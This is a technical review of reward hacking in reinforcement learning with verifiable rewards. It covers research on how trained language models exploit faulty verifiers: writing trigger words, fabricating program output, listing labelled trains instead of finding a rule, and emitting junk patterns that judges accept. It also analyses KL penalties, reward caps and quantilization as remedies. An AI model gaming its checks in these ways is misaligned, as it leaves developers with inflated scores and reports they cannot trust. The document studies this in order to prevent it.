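When rewards are equal, the outcome depends on how training gets from one policy to the next. One influence is how often the policy already produces each response. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied why RLVR reduces the variety of accepted solutions. For two accepted responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probabilities $\pi(y_1)$ and $\pi(y_2)$, they derived the expected change in one update:

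$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+} K \left(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A^{+}$ is the advantage that both responses receive and $K$ is the group size. The more common response increases its lead in probability, and the lead grows faster as it gets larger. This favours honest work on the example prompt, where honest work starts at 10% and the exploit at 2%, but it favours the exploit on a harder prompt where honest work starts at 1%. A response much rarer than one in $K$ usually isn't sampled and loses probability. When Lochab and colleagues gave several accepted responses the same initial probability, random sampling alone caused one of them to dominate.

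The formula treats each response as separate, but in a language model an update on one prompt changes behaviour on others. An exploit that works on every prompt is reinforced by training on any of them, while each honest solution may need different reasoning, so how easily each is learned also matters. Moya and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint passed. The preliminary fine-tuning data was 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

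An accepted exploit earns the same reward as an accepted honest solution, but attempting the exploit earns more on average than trying to solve the problem. On the example prompt, honest attempts succeed about one time in ten and the exploit passes every time, so exploiting earns about ten times as much reward per attempt. A cap multiplies both averages by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses this difference in difficulty to detect exploits. It cuts a model's reasoning short at various points and measures how early the model can earn the reward, since an exploit usually takes less reasoning than the task.

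Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested which exploit a policy adopts first, using seven judge models and 14 patterns of junk response, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the policy first adopted the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the adopted pattern in 6 of those runs, and the policy's production rate alone did so in 2. Doubling the product roughly halved the time until the exploit took hold.

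The setting was artificial in that Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, to produce these patterns more often. They did this because the untrained policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Control runs without the fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

Exploits can also keep passing the tests for a long time without becoming more common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of leaky tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The leaks inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the amount of wrong code the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on unseen problems barely changed. Presumably the wrong programs had no common feature that the policy could learn to reproduce.

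### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The remaining factor is whether the exploit interferes with solving the task honestly. Egashira and colleagues isolated this factor by adding errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. Their task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four responses per question and 256 responses per step. Some verifiers accepted any response that contained a chosen word, such as "python" or "Certainly". Others accepted near misses, meaning answers whose error was below a set fraction of the true value. For comparison, other verifiers accepted wrong answers at random.

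The table gives the percentage of right answers on 500 new questions, with 16 attempts at each.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those off by less than 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Those off by less than 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
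| Those containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two words earned exactly the same reward and both are trivial to write, but the policy learned to write different things along with them. It opened its response with "Certainly" and then worked through the sum as usual, but with "python" it wrote a short program followed by made-up output, and copied its final answer from that output. In one example it gave −33.054 where the right answer is 79.637.

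At the start, an honest attempt without the trigger word succeeds about a fifth of the time. In a group with one "python" response and three honest attempts, all three honest attempts fail about 51% of the time. When they do, GRPO gives the "python" response an advantage of +1.73 and each honest attempt −0.58, so the policy learns to avoid working through the sum. When the trigger word is "Certainly", a response can contain both the word and the working, so rewarding the word doesn't penalize the working in the same way.

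Egashira and colleagues measure this relationship with what they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of sampled responses that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that response $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

The value is positive when responses with the trigger tend to be better than the other responses to the same question, and negative when they tend to be worse. To see how this value interacts with the trigger's initial frequency, the researchers repeated the experiment with several dozen three-word phrases, using one training run for each. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern, with true reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

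| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering. Training collapsed because the phrase was common and correlated with bad answers. "Let me verify" also correlated with bad answers, but it was rarer and faded before the policy could rely on it. Phrases that correlated with good answers spread whether they were common or rare, and led training to plateau.

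The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did not harm it. Forecasting with conditional advantage requires both the trigger and the true reward, but a developer who had both could repair the verifier instead.

### How saturation produces a plateau

With the near-miss rule, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the full reward, whether or not the answer was right, and training had almost nothing left to compare. If the verifier accepts each response with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses all get the same verdict is

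$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

by Bay and Yearick's formula. With groups of four and an acceptance rate of 20%, as at the start of the arithmetic task, this is 41%. At an acceptance rate of 99% it is 96%, so of the 64 groups in each step only two or three produce an update. Even those few updates mostly teach the policy to avoid the rare response that has neither the right answer nor the trigger.

Rewards also saturate in honest training, but only after the policy has learned the task. An exploit makes them saturate earlier, and accuracy stops improving at whatever level it has reached. The model may still be able to solve the task. The Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" trigger got at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 90.0% of questions, almost the same as the 91.0% after training with a perfect verifier, but it was unreliable on a single attempt. Lowering the cap cannot restart the learning,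 because 16 identical rewards are equally uninformative whether each is 0.5 or 1.

Saturation also explains why an occasional perfect check works well against plateaus. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step. Accuracy now kept rising in the runs that had plateaued, though later than with a perfect verifier throughout. The trigger persisted, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still climbed to 1. But once that verifier accepted everything, its steps had almost no effect, and the perfect check supplied nearly all the remaining training signal.

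The same schedule slowed the collapse only slightly against "python". Before saturation, nine faulty steps out of ten pushed the policy further from honest working than one good step could correct. A perfect check on every second step prevented the collapse, but checking that often is difficult when each check is resource-intensive.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier error that nobody planted. Its tasks, from the SLR-Bench benchmark, describe a set of trains and their cars and state which trains are eastbound. The model must find a general rule and write it as a short logic program, for example "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier runs the program and checks that it labels every train correctly. The check is deterministic and uses no judge model, but a program that lists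 the eastbound trains by name gets the same passing score as a real rule.

To find such answers, Helff and colleagues ran each program a second time on a copy of the task that gave every train and car a new name and changed nothing else. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5-nano passed the first check and failed the second on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5-mini did so on 59 of them at high reasoning effort and on none at low effort. Some answers from the larger GPT-5 wrote the list in the form of a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

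The GPT-4 and Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR, never took the shortcut. That comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods and the models differ in many other ways. Comparing two open models, OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, is somewhat better. OLMo-3 took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took 13.

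The strongest evidence comes from two training runs that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and differed only in the verifier. One run used the original check as the reward and the other used the renaming check, with a maximum reward of 10. In the first run, the rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward under the original check kept rising while the reward under the renaming check levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

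A cap of 5 on the original reward would have given a list and a rule 5 points each. The renaming check separated them by testing the same program on a second task, which provided new evidence about the response. This removed the incentive for the exploit, but by repairing the verifier rather than reshaping its score. The check also relies on the fact that a valid rule in this task never depends on names.

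Blocking one exploit doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do the task honestly instead. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the junk pattern that had previously taken over and retrained from the same starting policy. In one run, another pattern took over only 10 steps later than the first had, and in the other, 20 steps later.

### When a cap still helps

A cap becomes useful when the exploit incurs a penalty that honest work does not. Suppose an exploit scores 100, an honest program scores 2, and the training code subtracts a penalty of 0.5 from the exploit's score after applying any cap. Without a cap, the exploit still leads by 97.5 points. With a cap of 2, the exploit's final score is 1.5 and the honest program's is 2.

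On a pass/fail task, a penalty of 0.5 is enough by itself to make the exploit worse than an honest solution, because the exploit then earns 0.5 and the honest solution earns 1. A cap can still help by making the penalty larger relative to the reward. With a cap of 0.4, the exploit would earn −0.1, less than a failure earns.

However, the penalty has to lower the exploit's reward more than that of a legitimate solution. A KL penalty can do this when the reference model rarely produces the exploit, as can deducting reward when a reliable detector flags the exploit. A length penalty may instead favor the exploit, since many exploits need less reasoning than solving the task.

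A cap can also work when the exploit is unreliable. An exploit that scores 100 in one attempt out of 20 and otherwise scores 0 has an average score of 5, which beats an honest program that always scores 2. A cap of 2 cuts the exploit's average to 0.1, which removes the incentive to use it. This is the low-probability, high-payoff case that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes.

On pass/fail tasks, the policy may not adopt an unreliable exploit even without a cap. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't adopt the exploit, and the results were close to those with a perfect verifier. An exploit's success rate matters relative to that of the other responses in the group. Lyu and colleagues saw the frequency of one junk pattern stay flat when the judge accepted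 it 30% of the time, because the judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's ordinary responses.

The other condition is that honest work often reaches the cap. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits took over in 12 of 21 runs on hard prompts, after the researchers had fine-tuned the policy to produce the junk patterns. Exploits never took over on easy prompts, which the untrained policy solved 76.1% of the time. The judges accepted the patterns equally often in both settings, but an accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard prompts, because fewer of the other responses in its group had passed.

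A developer could train only on tasks that the policy often solves honestly, but would then give up the harder tasks, where the policy has the most left to learn.

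## What a KL penalty does to an exploit at the optimum

The KL penalty is the usual candidate for penalizing exploits more than honest work. With unlimited training and a perfectly flexible model, a short calculation gives the resulting policy.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

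$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The fraction is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$, and the sum averages the logarithm of that factor over the policy's responses. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a policy produces only responses that together had probability 0.1 under the reference model, and keeps their relative probabilities, its divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

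Training with the penalty maximizes average reward minus the divergence, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, one nat of divergence costs as much as 0.1 points of average reward.

### Deriving the optimal policy

To find the best policy, write both terms as one sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

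$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

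Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The reference model is the prior, and the reward is the evidence that revises it. A pass/fail verifier gives the same reward to an honest solution and an exploit that both pass, so the update does not change the odds between them.

### Equal rewards keep their original odds

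GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, express this through the odds between any two responses. Dividing one optimal probability by the other cancels $Z$ and leaves

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero at every $\beta$. On the example prompt, the reference model solves the task honestly 10% of the time and exploits it 2% of the time, so the odds of an honest solution to an exploit stay at 5 to 1 however strong the penalty is.

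| $\beta$ | Honest | Exploit | Failure | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference model) | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0 |
| 1 | 22.5% | 4.5% | 73.0% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 41.8% | 8.4% | 49.8% | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 79.4% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.03% | 2.12 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, each accepted response gets a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and each failure gets a weight of 1. Dividing by $Z \approx 1.77$ gives the probabilities in the table. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ doubles the frequency of both honest work and the exploit, which rises from about 8% to 17%.

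The exploit's share of responses on this prompt can't exceed 16.7%, even as $\beta$ approaches zero. That limit depends on how often the reference model exploits the task relative to solving it honestly. On a harder prompt, where the reference model solves the task 1% of the time and exploits it 2% of the time, the same calculation at $\beta = 0.1$ gives about 33% honest work and 67% exploits. Holding the exploit to 5% on the first prompt requires a $\beta$ of about 0.87, which also holds honest work to 25%.

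*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes RLVR at this optimum as a filter. It changes how often the policy produces accepted responses but not the mixture of those responses, so the hacked share of accepted responses on each prompt equals the reference model's at every $\beta$. The share pooled over several prompts can still change. If a training set consists of the two prompts above, exploits make up 27% of all accepted responses under the reference model and 42% at $\beta = 0.1$. The pooled share rises because the hard prompt now contributes as many accepted responses as the easier one, while the share on each prompt stays the same. A developer who tracks only the pooled share could mistake this rise for a growing preference for exploits.

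The KL penalty depends on how a policy divides its accepted answers between honest solutions and exploits. A policy that solves the example prompt honestly 10% of the time and exploits it 60% of the time has a divergence of 1.72 nats. A policy with the same 70% acceptance rate that keeps the reference model's 5-to-1 odds in favour of honest solutions has a divergence of only 0.91 nats. The penalty therefore favours the second policy and pulls the first towards it. On the harder prompt, where the reference model favours the exploit 2 to 1, the penalty would preserve that ratio just as strongly, because it penalizes any departure from the reference model's odds.

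If the verifier overscores the exploit, a weak penalty can't maintain even those odds. Suppose the exploit earns 1.1 and honest work earns 1. By the formula for the odds, the two are then equally likely at $\beta = 0.1 / \ln 5 \approx 0.062$, and the exploit is more likely at any lower $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used setting, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the exploit's odds by about $10^{43}$. Deducting 0.1 from the exploit's reward would divide its odds by the same factor.

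The same $\beta$ also has very different effects on easy and hard prompts. Dymetman (2026) calculates in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that reaching a 90% acceptance rate takes a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the reference model already passes 90% of the time, the reward needs no weight. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target acceptance rate and calculating $\beta$ from it.

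### Adding a cap

On a pass/fail task, a cap of $c$ changes the weight of an accepted response from $e^{1/\beta}$ to $e^{c/\beta}$, which is the same as raising the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/c$. For example, a cap of 0.5 with $\beta = 0.25$ has the same optimum as no cap with $\beta = 0.5$. The cap only moves the policy to a row of the table with a larger $\beta$, where both exploits and honest solutions are rarer. Under GRPO, the cap usually has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

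On tasks with graded scores, a reward cap and a KL penalty together limit an exploit that neither would limit alone. Suppose the exploit scores 100, honest work scores 2 and failures score 0, with the same starting frequencies as before and $\beta = 1$. Without a cap, the exploit's weight is $e^{100}$ against $e^2$ for honest work, so the optimal policy exploits almost every time. With a cap of 2, both weights are $e^2$ and the exploit levels off at 8.4%.

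This generalizes to a bound. If every reward lies between 0 and $c$, every weight is at least 1, so their average $Z$ is also at least 1. No exploit has a weight above $e^{c/\beta}$. If $E$ is the set of all exploits on a prompt, then

$$\pi^*(E) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(E)\, e^{c/\beta}$$

The bound is useful only when its right-hand side is below 1, which requires

$$\beta > \frac{c}{\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(E))}$$

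With a cap of 1, the bound on an exploit that starts at 2% of responses is below 100% only if $\beta$ is above 0.26. The threshold is 0.11 for the junk patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied, which started at about one in 9,200 responses, and 0.072 for an exploit that starts at one in a million. At $\beta = 0.2$, the bound keeps the one-in-a-million exploit below 0.015%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the factor $e^{1000}$ has 435 digits, so the bound is too loose to limit any exploit a developer could hope to measure.

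On the example prompt at $\beta = 0.1$, the upper bound on the exploit's probability is 440, which restricts nothing, yet the exploit reaches only 16.7% because honest solutions earn the same reward and take most of the probability. The bound matters most when honest solutions are too rare to limit the exploit in this way. If the reference model exploits a prompt 2% of the time and never solves it honestly, the exploit reaches 99.8% at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 13.1% at $\beta = 0.5$, just under the bound of 14.8%. However, a penalty strong enough to hold back a rare exploit also holds back honest solutions that are equally rare, as they can be on hard tasks.

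The bound also assumes that each response gets one total reward of at most $c$. An agent that collects rewards over many steps can exceed the bound. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example with two actions that earn 1 and 0, which the reference policy chooses equally often. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy chooses the rewarded action 73% of the time. It is therefore about 2,000 times as likely as the reference policy to choose that action 20 times in a row, and this ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer.

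### Sampling from the best fraction instead

Quantilization limits the same ratio without a KL penalty. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to maximizing a score that might be wrong. A quantilizer ranks the responses of a base distribution by score and samples at random from the top fraction $q$. *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that this makes no response more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

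The factor $1/q$ corresponds to $e^{c/\beta}$, but it doesn't require capping the scores, because only their ranking matters. An exploit that starts at 2% can't exceed 20% at $q = 0.1$, whether it scores 3 or 3 million. However, honest work and exploits that both pass are still tied. With $q = 0.5$ on the example prompt, the top half contains all the accepted responses and some failures, giving 20% honest work and 4% exploits. If $q$ is smaller than the 12% of responses that pass, the quantilizer needs a rule for breaking ties. A definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the probability among tied responses in proportion to the base distribution, so the odds of honest work to exploits are again 5 to 1.

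Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, with human play as the base distribution. Agents trained to maximize the flawed score exploited it in all three, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation of the human players in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization in this way sacrifices too much performance for the safety it provides. The objection applies equally to a large $\beta$, since both methods restrict good and bad departures from the base distribution alike.

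### Rare exploits with enormous scores

The need for a cap is clearest when scores have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of a response's true value and an error, and proves that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as $e^{-t}$, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential, as $1/t^3$ does.

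With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can raise its average score by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. To gain at least 10 points on average, it can produce responses that score above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behave like the reference model. The table gives the resulting KL divergence when the reference model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and when it is $e^{-t}$.

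| Score threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.00 |

The KL divergence is roughly the frequency of the extreme responses times the logarithm of how much more common they have become. Under the light tail, that logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and cancels the falling frequency. Under the heavy tail it grows much more slowly, so the same gain requires less and less KL divergence. In the last row the policy behaves like the reference model 99.99% of the time, so its true performance has barely changed, although its average score has risen by at least 10. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the formula for the optimum, $Z$ becomes infinite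 and no best policy exists.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. But independence is a strong assumption, and an exploit violates it by definition because it is a large error on a response with low true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only responses of middling quality have errors. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher scores leads back to mediocre responses.

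Their theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found none that raised the score enough to justify the increase in KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.026 points.

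A cap completely fixes the heavy-tail failure. If no response can earn more than $c$, a policy that exploits 1% of the time gains at most $0.01c$ from it, so a large gain requires frequent exploits and therefore a substantial KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort tasks whose true rewards are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped rewards, for instance, has no reason to distinguish a large profit or loss from an enormous one. Rewards on pass/fail tasks already stop at 1, so a cap has no heavy tail to fix there, and it doesn't break the ties.

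A different penalty can also deal with heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen by a huge factor. For the heavy-tailed policy in the table, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 11.5 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and 16.1 at 100,000, so it rises with the threshold, whereas KL falls. They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed errors.

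### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The calculations so far let the policy be any distribution over responses. Dymetman examines what happens when it must be a real language model, and first explains why pass/fail training needs a KL penalty. Without one, every policy that always passes gets the maximum reward, whether it repeats one accepted response or keeps the full variety of the reference model's accepted responses. The penalty breaks this tie, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model with all rejected responses removed.

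A language model often can't represent the filtered model, because it writes one token at a time and would have to adjust every early choice to a verdict that depends on the whole response. Memorizing a single accepted response is far easier. When $\beta$ is small, even a slight advantage in acceptance rate outweighs a large departure from the reference model. In one of Dymetman's examples, the reference model passes half the time. One policy passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference model's mix of accepted responses, while another passes 98% of the time but writes the same response 88% of the time. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

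Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't check the last token against the first. It can pass reliably only by committing to particular sequences, and the easiest way is to repeat one token three times. At $\beta = 0.5$ the trained policy spread its output over about 19 sequences. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences of identical tokens, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one of those three. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six accepted sequences whose tokens aren't all identical.

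Dymetman's example has no exploits, but relabelling its sequences shows how the effect could change an exploit's share. Suppose the three repetitive sequences are exploits and the other six accepted ones are honest. The filtered model would have a hacked share of about 51%, the same as the reference model, while the trained policy's share at $\beta = 0.2$ would be at least 97%. If the repetitive sequences were the honest ones, exploits would nearly vanish. The guarantee of unchanged odds therefore fails, and the shift favours whichever accepted responses the model can produce most reliably. Exploits will often have this advantage, because a stock phrase that a judge wrongly accepts on every prompt is easier to produce reliably than a correct proof.

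Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem. The collapse also occurred for small $\beta$ when the policy could see both earlier tokens and represent the filtered model exactly, because the early updates pushed the policy towards a single sequence. Starting from a policy trained at a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering $\beta$ in stages.

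Another remedy is to train directly towards the filtered model. The usual KL objective can't do this, because the divergence from the filtered model is infinite for any policy that gives rejected responses even a tiny probability. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of divergences that stay finite and put more weight on covering all the accepted responses. On a benchmark of formal proofs in Lean, its method solved a wider range of problems over repeated attempts than any earlier method in the comparison. With a faulty verifier, however, the filtered model contains the reference model's exploits in their original proportion, so even a policy that matched it exactly would have a hacked share of 17% on the example prompt.

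## KL penalties and their alternatives in training runs

At the optimum, a KL penalty keeps genuine solutions and exploits that the verifier accepts in the same ratio as in the reference model. But training runs are finite, often use a very small coefficient, and train one set of parameters on many prompts. Depending on the verifier and the coefficient, the penalty has rescued a run, slowed its decline, made no visible difference or lowered its accuracy.

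### An early finding with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Smaller reward models, trained on its preferences, supplied the reward for a policy trained with PPO. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve

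$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

fitted the gold score well, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model.

Varying the KL coefficient didn't change the curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, at a point that an unpenalized run also passed through, so it affected quality in the same way as stopping training early. Penalized runs did score higher on the small reward model at a given divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

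In the later dialogue experiments of Fu and colleagues, a stronger penalty improved the win rate, which is compatible with this. Stopping early also helps a run that would otherwise go past its peak.

### Why RLVR recipes drop the penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards. The Kimi team kept it for training stability.

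Researchers drop the KL penalty for different reasons. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty is suited to learned reward models, whose training data comes from the reference policy. If a program can check the answer, there is no learned reward model to protect, and removing the penalty saves memory and computation. The recipe for *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of two H100 processors. *LORE* (2025), which describes a model for judging search results, omits it because the penalty restricted exploration too much after supervised fine-tuning.

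The case for dropping the KL penalty on verifiable tasks depends on how good the verifier is. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a rule-based checker, a KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and barely affected the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When a small judge model scored the answers instead, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. A developer who drops the penalty because it lowers accuracy with a rule-based checker may therefore lose a useful defence when a model judges the answers.

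A KL penalty can also keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task. That term kept the policy close to the recent snapshot that had generated the training responses. This limited drift during repeated updates on the same data but gave no lasting protection to the original model's behaviour.

### The same wrong answer on many prompts

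The KL optimum is calculated separately for each prompt, whereas a language model learns from all prompts with shared parameters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues examined this difference with a task small enough to compute exactly. The 64 prompts are multiplications of two numbers from 2 to 9, and the policy, a transformer with 101,706 parameters, answers with two digits. Because there are only 100 possible responses, they could calculate the probability of each at every training step.

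For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer, such as "83" for 7 × 8. In one version each prompt had its own planted answer, in another all 64 prompts shared the same one, and other versions fell between these two. The false-positive rate was always one in 99 wrong strings. After supervised training that included some planted answers, the policy had an initial accuracy of 44.1% and a mean hacked share across prompts of 12.8%.

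The table gives the average change in the hacked share after training without a KL penalty.

| Training method | Planted answer accepted on 1 prompt | Accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.2 points | +2.8 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |
| Plain gradient descent | −7.7 points | +86.7 points |

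The ten runs behind the small rise in the first row ended with hacked shares from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting level. The suppression on the left also depends on the learning rate, because at 0.01 the shares of the narrowly accepted answers grew too. But at every learning rate where training converged, the widely accepted answer ended with a higher share than the narrowly accepted ones.

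Subtracting the average reward causes this. If the policy passes a fraction $V$ of the time, a planted answer has an advantage of $1-V$ on prompts that accept it and $-V$ on prompts that reject it. With shared parameters, an update on one prompt also changes the probability of the same answer on the others.

Suppose the policy gives the planted answer equally often on all 64 prompts, every update carries over fully to the other prompts, and $V$ is 0.5. If 4 prompts accept the answer, the updates sum to 4 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.5 = −28, and the answer becomes rarer on every prompt, including the 4 where it passes. If 48 prompts accept it, the sum is 48 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.5 = +16, and the answer becomes more common. Once the pass rate, and with it $V$, reaches 0.9, the second sum becomes 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6. The same error can therefore become more common early in training and rarer later.

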